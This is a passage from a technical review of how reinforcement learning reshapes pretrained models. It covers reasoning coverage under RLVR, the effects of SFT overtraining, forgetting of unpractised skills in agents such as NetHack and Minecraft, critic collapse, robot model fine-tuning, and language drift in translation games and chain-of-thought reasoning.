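A base model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL. The base model caught up when only the final answer had to be correct, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025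 AIME contests at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and RL did not improve results on the science and mathematics set where Yue and colleagues had seen the 9-point gap. The method also depends on an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran that model several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases by hand, but its judgements might still be biased towards the tidier style that RL produces.

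Yue and colleagues had done a smaller check by hand. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sample with correct reasoning. Among the hardest contest problems, five of six did, with one ambiguous case left out. These checks covered few problems and a smaller model, so guessing may still have inflated the base model's score on harder sets. But they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect, especially since the decline also appeared in programming, where a program must pass every test.

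A model can learn to solve new problems during RL even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When RL updated the model only on problems with no correct answer among eight initial samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Further training on problems that the model already solved seems to have caused much of the loss.

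*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar distinction. According to the paper, RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is already correct, and does harm when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives another more often. Most of the benefit of the paper's training method came from preserving the model's ability to solve problems of the second kind. Since the expected RL step on a single prompt favours correct answers, the harm presumably comes from small samples that miss them, or from updates on other prompts.

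*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives the clearest evidence that whether RL raises or lowers coverage depends on the task. Training Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, however, RL raised pass@1 by 6.1 points to 9.9% and pass@1024 by 17 points to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a programming benchmark.

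The same work compared solution methods on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. Those methods need not be new, because a method that the base model uses once in 50 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 16. RL can raise coverage by amplifying rare methods and lower it by suppressing others.

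The changes RL makes may lie close to the output. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR improved arithmetic reasoning by altering the final output distribution, without reshaping the model's internal representations of errors. This supports the view that many lost solutions remain in the network with low probability, though arithmetic is a narrow test.

### Whether SFT comes first

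In *RL Excursions during Pretraining*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) examined whether the narrowing depends on the stage before RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, using the same mathematics questions throughout.

On school-level problems, SFT raised pass@32, and the RL that followed lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept improving. RL straight from the base model raised both measures. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already trained the model on worked solutions to these exact questions, so RL mostly concentrated on those solutions instead of finding others.

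Bansal and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the conference version that narrowing arises only when RL follows SFT. The results of Yue and colleagues do not fit that claim, because their mathematics models lost coverage without any SFT. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference, since many of Yue and colleagues' base models had not yet overtaken the RL versions at 32 attempts. A small model early in training also has far more problems left to learn, whereas Qwen's pretraining data may already have contained many worked solutions.

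Skipping SFT can preserve variety but still produce a weaker model. On harder competition problems, RL alone improved the base model by 5 to 10 points but never matched the models that had received SFT. Its results also depended heavily on the random seed between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, and Bansal and colleagues reported the best of four runs for the earlier checkpoints.

### Problems solved and lost during training

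Coverage can also shrink and grow from one checkpoint to the next. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints while training three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 4,000 math problems. They counted the benchmark questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final model got wrong, a pattern they call temporal forgetting.

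The 7-billion-parameter model answered 58.7% of questions on an olympiad benchmark correctly at one or more checkpoints, but only 39.7% at the end, a difference of 19 points. On an easier mathematics set, the difference was 15.8 points. Temporal forgetting was usually higher with SFT on the same problems. Averaged over three benchmarks, it ranged from 20.5% to 26.7% with GRPO and from 27.4% to 32.3% with SFT. The abstract describes the full range, 6.4% to 56.1%, as a share of final errors, but the paper defines temporal forgetting as a share of all benchmark questions.

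Much of this could be chance. The highest figures come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of such questions right at least once. Li and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which removes sampling noise, but a tiny change in the parameters can still change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. The count also grows with the number of checkpoints, even if the model gets no worse at anything.

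In a second, more informative experiment, they drew 64 answers per problem, either all from the final model or spread evenly over the eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 points on the 2024 AIME, 13 on another contest set and 4 on the 2025 AIME. Spreading would have gained nothing if all the checkpoints had the same chance of solving each problem, so the checkpoints did differ in what they could solve. The gain might come from solutions that training found and then lost, or from earlier checkpoints whose range of answers RL had not yet narrowed.

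### SFT checkpoints that are already too narrow

RL can only reinforce responses that SFT has left reasonably likely, and long SFT can reduce their number before RL begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 passes over 5,000 programming problems, then trained each checkpoint with 400 steps of GRPO and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over three seeds on 40 test problems. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The peak scores come from tests during training with 20 samples per problem, and the last two columns come from separate tests with 128 samples per problem.

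| SFT passes | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 before RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint that scored best before RL scored worst afterwards. The size of the gap depends on the test, with 32 points between the peak scores but only 4 between the final scores with 128 samples. On the larger test, every checkpoint lost coverage during RL, and the loss ranged from 1.7 points for the checkpoint with 1.9 passes of SFT to 14.8 points for the one with 5.8 passes.

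Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to GRPO groups in which all the answers earn the same reward, which provide no learning signal. With a success rate *p* and eight answers per group, this happens with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which exceeds one half when *p* is below 0.083. The most heavily trained checkpoint started above that level, but in one run its success rate had fallen to 0.02 by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups give no signal. This explains why the model stopped learning, but not the initial fall in its success rate, which happened while most groups still had mixed rewards.

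Neither a KL penalty nor smoothing the training targets rescued the collapsed checkpoint, and Aphale and Liu calculate that doubling the group size would only halve the threshold. The problem did not appear in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35% to 41% of problems on a single attempt before RL. Its pass@10 rose by 0.3 to 2.4 points regardless of how long SFT lasted. The model was also larger and from another family, so the comparison cannot show that the higher success rate alone protected it.

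In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern under more extreme conditions. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model either 2 or 32 passes of SFT on mathematics. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and slightly improved the average score over eight benchmarks, from 9.1% to 10.0%. RL then added 7.9 points to the 2-pass model but only 4.9 to the 32-pass model. For customer-service agents built on Qwen3-8B, longer SFT lowered the score after RL on retail tasks from 78.3% to 70.3% but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1% to 19.9%.

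Their measurements do not fit the vanishing-signal explanation. The model with 32 passes had larger gradients during RL than the other, yet its parameters moved less and its scores improved less. Low entropy goes with poor RL results in both studies, but there may be more than one reason for this link.

Liu and colleagues also repaired the over-trained model before RL. They averaged its parameters equally with those of the base model, then reset a small set of neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The repair cut the average score from 10.0% to 5.4%. After RL, however, the repaired model scored 17.5%, compared with 14.9% for the unrepaired over-trained model and 17.0% for the model that stopped SFT after 2 passes.

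## Loss of skill in situations the policy does not visit

A model uses the same parameters in every situation, so RL can also change what it does in situations that never come up during training. Researchers call this interference. In a long task, interference can destroy a skill before the model gets far enough to use it.

### How interference works

An RL step uses only the states that the current policy reaches. To change the action probabilities there, it adjusts parameters that also determine the actions in other states. For a small step, the side effect on another state is proportional to the inner product of the two states' gradients, which measure how strongly each parameter affects the output in each state. The product is zero if the two states depend on separate parameters. Harm in a state the agent often visits lowers the reward, so later steps correct it, but harm in a state the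 agent never visits goes uncorrected and can build up over thousands of steps.

Wołczyk and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to take it home. It observes only −*c* on the way out and *c* on the way back. Its score for stepping right is *wo* + *b*, where *o* is the observation and *w* and *b* are the only two parameters. The agent already knows the return trip and has to learn the outward one. A gradient step that raises the outward score by 1 + *c*² units changes the return score by 1 − *c*² units. With *c* = 0.5, the outward score rises by 1.25 and the return score by 0.75, even though the agent should walk left on the return trip. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when *c* was small. It was also worse when the apple was far away, because early in training the agent then rarely reached it.

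Their other example has two states and a single parameter, θ. In state *s*₀, the agent moves to *s*₁ with probability θ and earns 1, or stays and earns nothing. In *s*₁, it stays with probability *f* = 2|θ − 0.5| and earns 1, or falls back to *s*₀ and loses 1. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one a step earlier. The expected total from *s*₀ is then

$$v_0(\theta)=10\,\frac{\theta\,\bigl(1-0.9(1-f)\bigr)}{1-0.9f+0.9\,\theta}$$

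The best policy is θ = 1, which moves to *s*₁ at once, stays there and earns a total of 10. An agent pretrained only in *s*₁ might instead have θ = 0. It behaves perfectly in *s*₁, because *f* = 1, but it never leaves *s*₀. Raising θ helps at first, since the agent begins to reach *s*₁, but it also lowers *f*. At θ = 0.11, *f* has fallen to 0.78 and the total is 2.22. Any further small increase in θ would reduce the total, so training stops there. If *f* had stayed at 1, the total would have kept rising to 10. (The example comes from the paper's appendix, where the running text pairs this formula for *f* with a different scenario, but the figure captions and the reported values fit the version given here.)

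The gradient in this example is exact, so it includes the harm done in *s*₁. That harm has little weight at first because the agent is rarely in *s*₁. A real agent estimates the gradient from samples, and a state that does not appear in them contributes nothing to the estimate.

### Skills needed only later in a task

Wołczyk and colleagues describe two common ways this happens. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent knows the later part of a task but not the beginning, and its behaviour in the later part deteriorates while it learns the beginning. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has copied an expert on the whole task, but with small errors. These errors add up, so the agent seldom reaches the later part of the task, and RL on the early states damages its behaviour in the later part.

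A variant of the two-state example illustrates the cloning gap. Staying in *s*₀ now earns 0.99, and *f* depends on θ in a different way. The best policy is still θ = 1, but if a copying error puts θ at 0.95, training moves it to 0.08, where the agent seldom moves to *s*₁. A small error can therefore change behaviour almost completely while reducing the total reward only from 10 to 9.93.

To test whether forgetting was the problem, Wołczyk and colleagues added penalties that hold the agent to its earlier behaviour. Let π\* be the pretrained policy, with parameters θ\*, and π_θ the policy in training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual parameters:

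$$L_{\text{EWC}}=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The weight *Fᵢ* is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the policy's log-probabilities with respect to parameter *i*. It is large for parameters that strongly affect the old behaviour. Cloning replay and kickstarting penalise changes in the actions instead:

$$L_{\text{replay}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]$$

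$$L_{\text{kick}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]$$

Cloning replay and kickstarting both use the forward KL and differ only in which states they average it over. Cloning replay uses a stored set *B* of states from pretraining, while kickstarting uses the states the current policy visits.

### NetHack

The NetHack agent, a network with 33 million parameters, has an imperfect cloning gap. It learned by behavioural cloning from 115 billion recorded steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scores about 5,200 points but rarely leaves the first level of the dungeon, whereas AutoAscend often goes deeper. The table shows averages over 1,000 games from the last checkpoint of each run.

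| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| RL from the cloned policy, no penalty | 647 | 1.02 |
| RL with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| RL with cloning replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| RL with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Without a penalty, RL erased the benefit of pretraining, and the agent ended with a lower score than one trained from scratch. Kickstarting doubled the cloned policy's score. The runs with penalties also differed in having no bonus for random exploration, but that bonus was small and seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

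Kickstarting works well here because the cloned policy learned from the whole game, so its choices are sensible in most states the agent visits. The penalty also applies when the agent reaches a new level. The weight on kickstarting shrank during training while the weight on cloning replay stayed fixed, so some of kickstarting's lead may come from the agent being freer to depart from the cloned policy later on.

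Kickstarting does not protect skills in states that the agent has yet to reach. The agent forgot how to play Sokoban, a puzzle level that lies deeper in the dungeon and does not appear in the agent's own games early in training. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this skill separately, using 200 saved games in which AutoAscend had just arrived at the level. The kickstarted agent struggled to keep its performance there, while cloning replay preserved the skill by constantly rehearsing AutoAscend's solutions. This advantage hardly mattered in full games, because almost no agent made progress on the puzzle. The kickstarted agent averaged 0.04 on the game's Sokoban measure, and all the others averaged 0.00.

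### Montezuma's Revenge and the robot tasks

Kickstarting fails when the early states are new to the pretrained policy. It was never trained in those states, so its actions there are arbitrary, and the penalty pushes the agent to copy them when it needs to learn different ones. Wołczyk and colleagues found that kickstarting failed completely in both of their tests with a state coverage gap.

One test used Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and rewards are very rare. An agent was pretrained on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then trained with RL on the whole game from Room 1. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped sharply while it practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. Both cloning replay and EWC kept the success rate stable. With cloning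 replay, the agent also got the best overall score and explored more rooms. The result held for most other starting rooms, but in Room 14 cloning replay did not prevent the drop.

In the robot task, the agent could already do the last two of four stages. With cloning replay, it completed all four in 80% of attempts. Keeping old experience in the replay buffer came second and EWC third. Cloning replay normally used 10,000 stored states. It still worked with 100, but with a larger drop early in training.

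Wołczyk and colleagues also varied how many new stages came before the familiar ones. The table shows how much pretraining sped up learning on the final stage, where 0 means no faster than training from scratch and 1 means perfect success from the start.

| New stages first | No penalty | EWC | Cloning replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
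| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The confidence intervals for training without a penalty all include zero, so the decline in that column is uncertain. The gap between that column and cloning replay is far too large to be noise.

Forgetting depended heavily on the order of the stages. When the familiar stages came first, the agent forgot nothing and did as well without a penalty as with one, sometimes slightly better. This is good evidence that the agent loses the skill because it isn't practising it. Each stage had its own output layer, so the forgetting must have come through the shared layers underneath. Forgetting occurred even when the new stages were copies of the familiar ones with every observation shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.1 caused partial forgetting, and a shift of 1 caused total forgetting.

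Penalties of this kind have a cost when the pretrained policy is poor, because they also preserve its mistakes.

### Minecraft

OpenAI had run into the same problem two years earlier. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video, then fine-tuned it on videos of the early game. It then used RL to train the network to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way, starting with logs and planks.

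The RL loss included a KL term between the frozen pretrained policy and the current one, averaged over the states that the agent visited. This method is also called kickstarting. The researchers started with a high weight of 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each iteration, because a high weight stopped the agent from optimising the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills.

With the KL term, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers think the agent stalled because it lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to chop wood.

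This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly, because the researchers did not place the agent in later situations to see what it could still do. The evidence also comes from only one run of each kind. The run without the KL term used a lower learning rate, the best of five that the researchers tried, because at the standard rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the KL term also helped by limiting large policy changes early on, before the agent could estimate future rewards well.

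### Collapse caused by the value function

Bad estimates of future reward can ruin a policy even in states it visits often. Many RL algorithms train a value function, or critic, to predict future reward, and use its predictions to adjust the policy. Behavioural cloning does not train a critic, and if RL starts with a random one, the first updates change the policy in arbitrary ways. When OpenAI's researchers trained a Minecraft agent, they started the critic's output weights at zero, which appeared to prevent this damage.

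A pretrained critic can also cause an agent to lose skills. In offline RL, the agent learns a policy and a critic from recorded experience before it acts for itself. The critic is often trained to be pessimistic about actions missing from the recordings, because no data can correct an overestimate. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that this pessimism made agents lose their skills when they began to act.

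Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 0.8, but the critic estimates it at 0.2. The agent tries an action worth 0.5, and the critic correctly learns that value. The worse action now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it. In the experiments, performance recovered while the critic's estimates rose to a realistic range.

Their remedy is to keep the estimates above the value of some reference policy μ, usually the one that produced the recordings:

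$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\;\ge\;V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here *Q(s, a)* is the critic's estimate for an action and *V*^μ(*s*) is the true value of following μ. In practice, training stops pushing an estimate down once it falls below *V*^μ. If μ is worth 0.6 in the example, the pretrained action keeps an estimate of at least 0.6, so the action worth 0.5 no longer displaces it, though an action worth 0.7 still could. The method requires changing one line of code, and it beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

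In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) stopped training on the recordings when RL began on a simulated kitchen task. The success rates of two standard methods fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also dropped, despite its calibration. It then recovered, but the method struggled to improve beyond its starting level.

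The cause was a downward spiral in the critic's value estimates. A critic learns the value of a step partly from its own estimate for the next step. When the agent reached unfamiliar states, those estimates were far too low, and training spread the underestimates to other states. The critic's errors on the old recordings grew while its errors on new experience stayed small, which is again interference, but in the critic instead of the policy.

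As a fix, Zhou and colleagues propose a warm-up in which the frozen pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps before training starts, so that the critic first learns from states the policy visits. Performance still dipped at the start of RL but soon recovered, and the agents usually learned faster than those that kept the recordings. On a real robot arm, success at inserting a peg rose from 13 of 20 attempts to all 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes for the warm-up.

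A bad critic is not the only cause of early collapse. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen, but the agent still lost its skills when it was then trained without a penalty. The two causes need different remedies, because warming up the critic improves its estimates but doesn't protect skills that the agent won't use for a long time.

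Newer robot systems still have this problem with critics. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted the warm-up to these models by adding the policy's own attempts to the recorded data before RL. Together with a filter that keeps only actions the critic rates highly, this raised success rates by 79 percentage points and reduced the usual drop at the start of RL.

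### Large robot models

Current vision-language-action models can still collapse during RL, but in some setups they forget very little. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated tasks, one at a time. The model could not revisit earlier tasks, so the experiment directly tests whether it keeps skills it no longer practises. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns only a small correction to each weight matrix. Average forgetting stayed below 2 points in all the main experiments, including some with a different robot model or simulator.

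They then changed one part of the setup at a time. The figures are percentages, except that forgetting is in percentage points.

| Setup | Success before | Success after | Forgetting | Success on other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, LoRA, RL | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training instead of RL | 56.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Model with 12 million parameters | 66.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
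| No LoRA | 56.9 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The benefit of RL over supervised training agrees with the robot results of Shenfeld and colleagues, but the last two rows show that RL alone does not prevent collapse. The models in those rows ended far below their starting level even on the tasks they had trained on, so the failure was broader than forgetting one task while learning the next. The small model's forgetting score looks mild only because the model had learned so little to forget.

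Hu and colleagues attribute the large model's stability partly to weak interference. They used the same Fisher information as EWC to measure how much a new task's gradient points along directions that matter for pretraining, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. But they divided each model's Fisher values by the value for its most sensitive parameter, so a few extreme parameters could make interference in the large model look smaller than it is. Wołczyk and colleagues saw no clear effect of network size, but all their robot networks were tiny by comparison.

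LoRA seems to reduce forgetting by keeping weight changes small and even across layers, not just by restricting their rank. At rank 512, its updates had about the same average effective rank as those of full fine-tuning, but forgetting was 0.6 points with LoRA and 40.9 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much by one measure of total size, and much more unevenly across layers. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that LoRA reduces forgetting in robot models.

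When the model forgets so little, extra protection against forgetting can lower its performance. On the same tasks, EWC lowered final success from 81.2% to 66.1% because it made new tasks harder to learn, and it did not reduce forgetting.

Other developers limit what RL can change. In its main experiments, *π_RL* (2025) freezes the part of the model that processes images and language and trains only the part that produces actions. Training both parts was stable only with more cautious settings. *RL Token* (2026) describes a small separate policy that learns to adjust the large model's proposed actions and is penalized for moving far from them.

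Performance on individual tasks can also collapse while the agent practises all of them. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, trained a 450-million-parameter model with PPO on seven tasks at once. They counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting level. With a fixed amount of random exploration, at least one task collapsed in two of three runs. With a learned amount, four to six tasks collapsed in every run. Once success at a task reaches zero, the agent may never receive another reward for it, which would leave RL no signal for relearning the skill.

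Yardımcı and Çoğurcu reduced exploration in familiar states that the critic rated highly and increased it elsewhere. No task collapsed, but average success still fell from 65% to between 56% and 59%. This protection may depend on low numerical precision. The standard recipe they followed rounds the weights so coarsely that 96% of the weights in the action-producing part of the model did not change over three iterations. When they kept a more precise copy of the weights at the same learning rate, three of seven tasks collapsed with adaptive exploration and all seven collapsed with fixed exploration, in one run of each.

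## Drift of language that the reward does not check

RL can also change behaviour that the policy shows in every episode, if the reward does not depend on it. The usual example is language drift, a change in the words the policy produces on the way to an answer or a completed task. When only the correct answer or the completed task earns a reward, nothing in the objective keeps those words close to the ones that SFT taught.

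For a model that writes some reasoning *z* before its answer *y*, the probability of a given answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

The wording of *z* affects the reward only by changing how often the model reaches the correct answer. Suppose a model reasons in plain English 95% of the time, with a 70% success rate, and in an odd shorthand the other 5%, with an 80% success rate. The average reward is 0.705. The shorthand scores above this and plain English below it, so RL makes the shorthand more likely and plain English less likely. If both worked equally well, the model could still drift toward either one by chance, as in Geodesic's simulations of equally good answers.

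### The translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure drift exactly. A sender translates French into English, and a receiver translates that English into German. Each model first learned its task from translated talks, and the two then trained together on captions for 30,000 images. The sender's reward was the log-probability that the receiver gave to the correct German caption, with no term for the quality of the English. The receiver learned from the same captions by supervised training.

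The table gives BLEU scores, which measure the overlap in words and phrases with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training on the captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Receiver only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with fluency and image rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

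With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. The sender repeated words and dropped grammar. One sender also began to use "punk" for "child", in 15 of the 35 test captions whose human translation contained "child", and the receiver still produced the correct German word. No training example linked the two words, so the sender and receiver must have developed this use during the game.

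The fluency reward came from a separate language model that scored how probable each message was as English. That score does not depend on the French sentence, so a fluent message about something else can score just as well. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender using "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Their word counts show the same weakness. With the fluency reward, the sender reproduced 72% of articles and similar words, up from 57%, but only 39% of nouns, up from 38%, and 21% of adjectives, down from 32%.

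The image reward came from a model that scores how well a message matches the photograph the caption describes, which tied the words to something outside the game. With both rewards, the sender reproduced 43% of nouns and 33% of adjectives, and the researchers no longer saw swaps like "punk" for "child". The image reward did little by itself, however, and adding it to the fluency reward raised the English BLEU score by only 1.1 to 2.0 points, depending on the language model used. Scores varied by up to 1.9 points between runs, although a test on paired sentences found a significant difference in each case.

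Keeping the messages closer to English also improved the German. This may be because the two rewards left the sender with far fewer codes to search through.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to prevent drift without images or a fluency reward. Their method alternates between the task and short periods of imitation:

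1. Copy the current sender and receiver (the students) to create a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps.
3. Let the teacher sender translate French captions, and train the student sender to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on its messages for 300 steps.
5. Start again from the updated students.

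The idea comes from research on how languages evolve. A learner with little exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so brief imitation should pass on the teacher's progress and leave out much of its drift. In most rounds, a language model did assign higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. A long task phase gave poor results in a simpler game with an artificial vocabulary, presumably because the teacher had already drifted by the time the student imitated it.

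Lu and colleagues passed gradients directly through the messages instead of using policy-gradient RL, but the objective still depended only on the German. The table below gives the scores from their version of the translation game. The last column shows how often an image model picked the right photograph from 20 using only the English message.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU | Photograph found (%) |
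|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| Task objective only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7 |
| Task objective with replay of supervised data | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German score without lowering the English score, but it did not remove the pressure to drift. When the researchers stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score soon fell sharply. A study with 22 people found no statistically significant preference between seeded iterated learning and the original sender. Judges who saw the French preferred seeded iterated learning in 60% of comparisons, while judges who saw only the English preferred the original in 59%.

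The scores in the table come from the point in each run with the best German, so they don't show later damage. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the English of the replay method collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Seeded iterated learning avoided this collapse and its messages looked like good English, but its sender came to give human translations a much lower probability than the replay sender did. Combining the two methods prevented the collapse and gave the best English BLEU score, but the combination still fitted human translations less well than replay did.

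### Unlimited drift in theory

Modern reasoning models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning that often runs to thousands of words, before they answer. In RLVR, usually only the answer earns a reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of such a model as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\bigr]$$

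where *P*_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt *x*. This is a forward KL, so it becomes large when the model stops writing things that people would write. Nobody can compute *P*_human, but the proofs only need it to exist. Sullivan and Koller compare the definition to Shenfeld and colleagues' use of KL to predict forgetting, with human language in place of the starting model.

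Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They treat an RLVR run as any sequence of policies whose average reward never falls. Their proof uses a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the reward, but it pushes the probability of all other reasoning towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

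The second theorem puts a finite limit on drift during SFT. It defines an SFT run as any sequence of policies whose loss on the examples never rises. The proof assumes that the distribution behind the examples gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A model that gave any text zero probability would then have infinite loss, so a run whose loss never rises cannot drift without limit.

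The limit can be too high to matter in practice because its formula includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the SFT distribution. If people are 1,000 times as likely to write some text as the SFT distribution is to produce it, the limit is at least 999 nats. The ratio could be far larger for long passages.

Neither result predicts how much a model will drift. The strange policy in the first proof is theoretically possible, but real training takes small steps from a model that already writes ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR need not cause drift and that an SFT run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

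The third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward. A perfect policy gives only the best answer. Since people sometimes give other answers, this policy has infinite drift by definition. Blending a little of the perfect policy into the best policy allowed under some cap raises the reward. The blend must therefore exceed the cap, because otherwise the original policy would not have been the best one allowed.

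Drift can be large even when the model writes ordinary English. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but chooses the correct line of reasoning more often. Its drift is 1.18 nats at 99% accuracy and 3.01 nats at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

Sullivan and Koller reply that on a problem people fail to solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers. A model that gave correct answers after such reasoning would have changed what the words mean. But a model could also use plain English to write correct reasoning that few people would have thought of. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show how much reward is lost under a given cap, and it includes no experiment on this trade-off. In the translation game, rewards for keeping to English improved performance on the task.

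### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift mainly occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, because new ways of writing can then spread along with new ways of solving problems. They trained three small base models on school-level word problems, using either SFT on written solutions or RLVR, with five random seeds for each combination.

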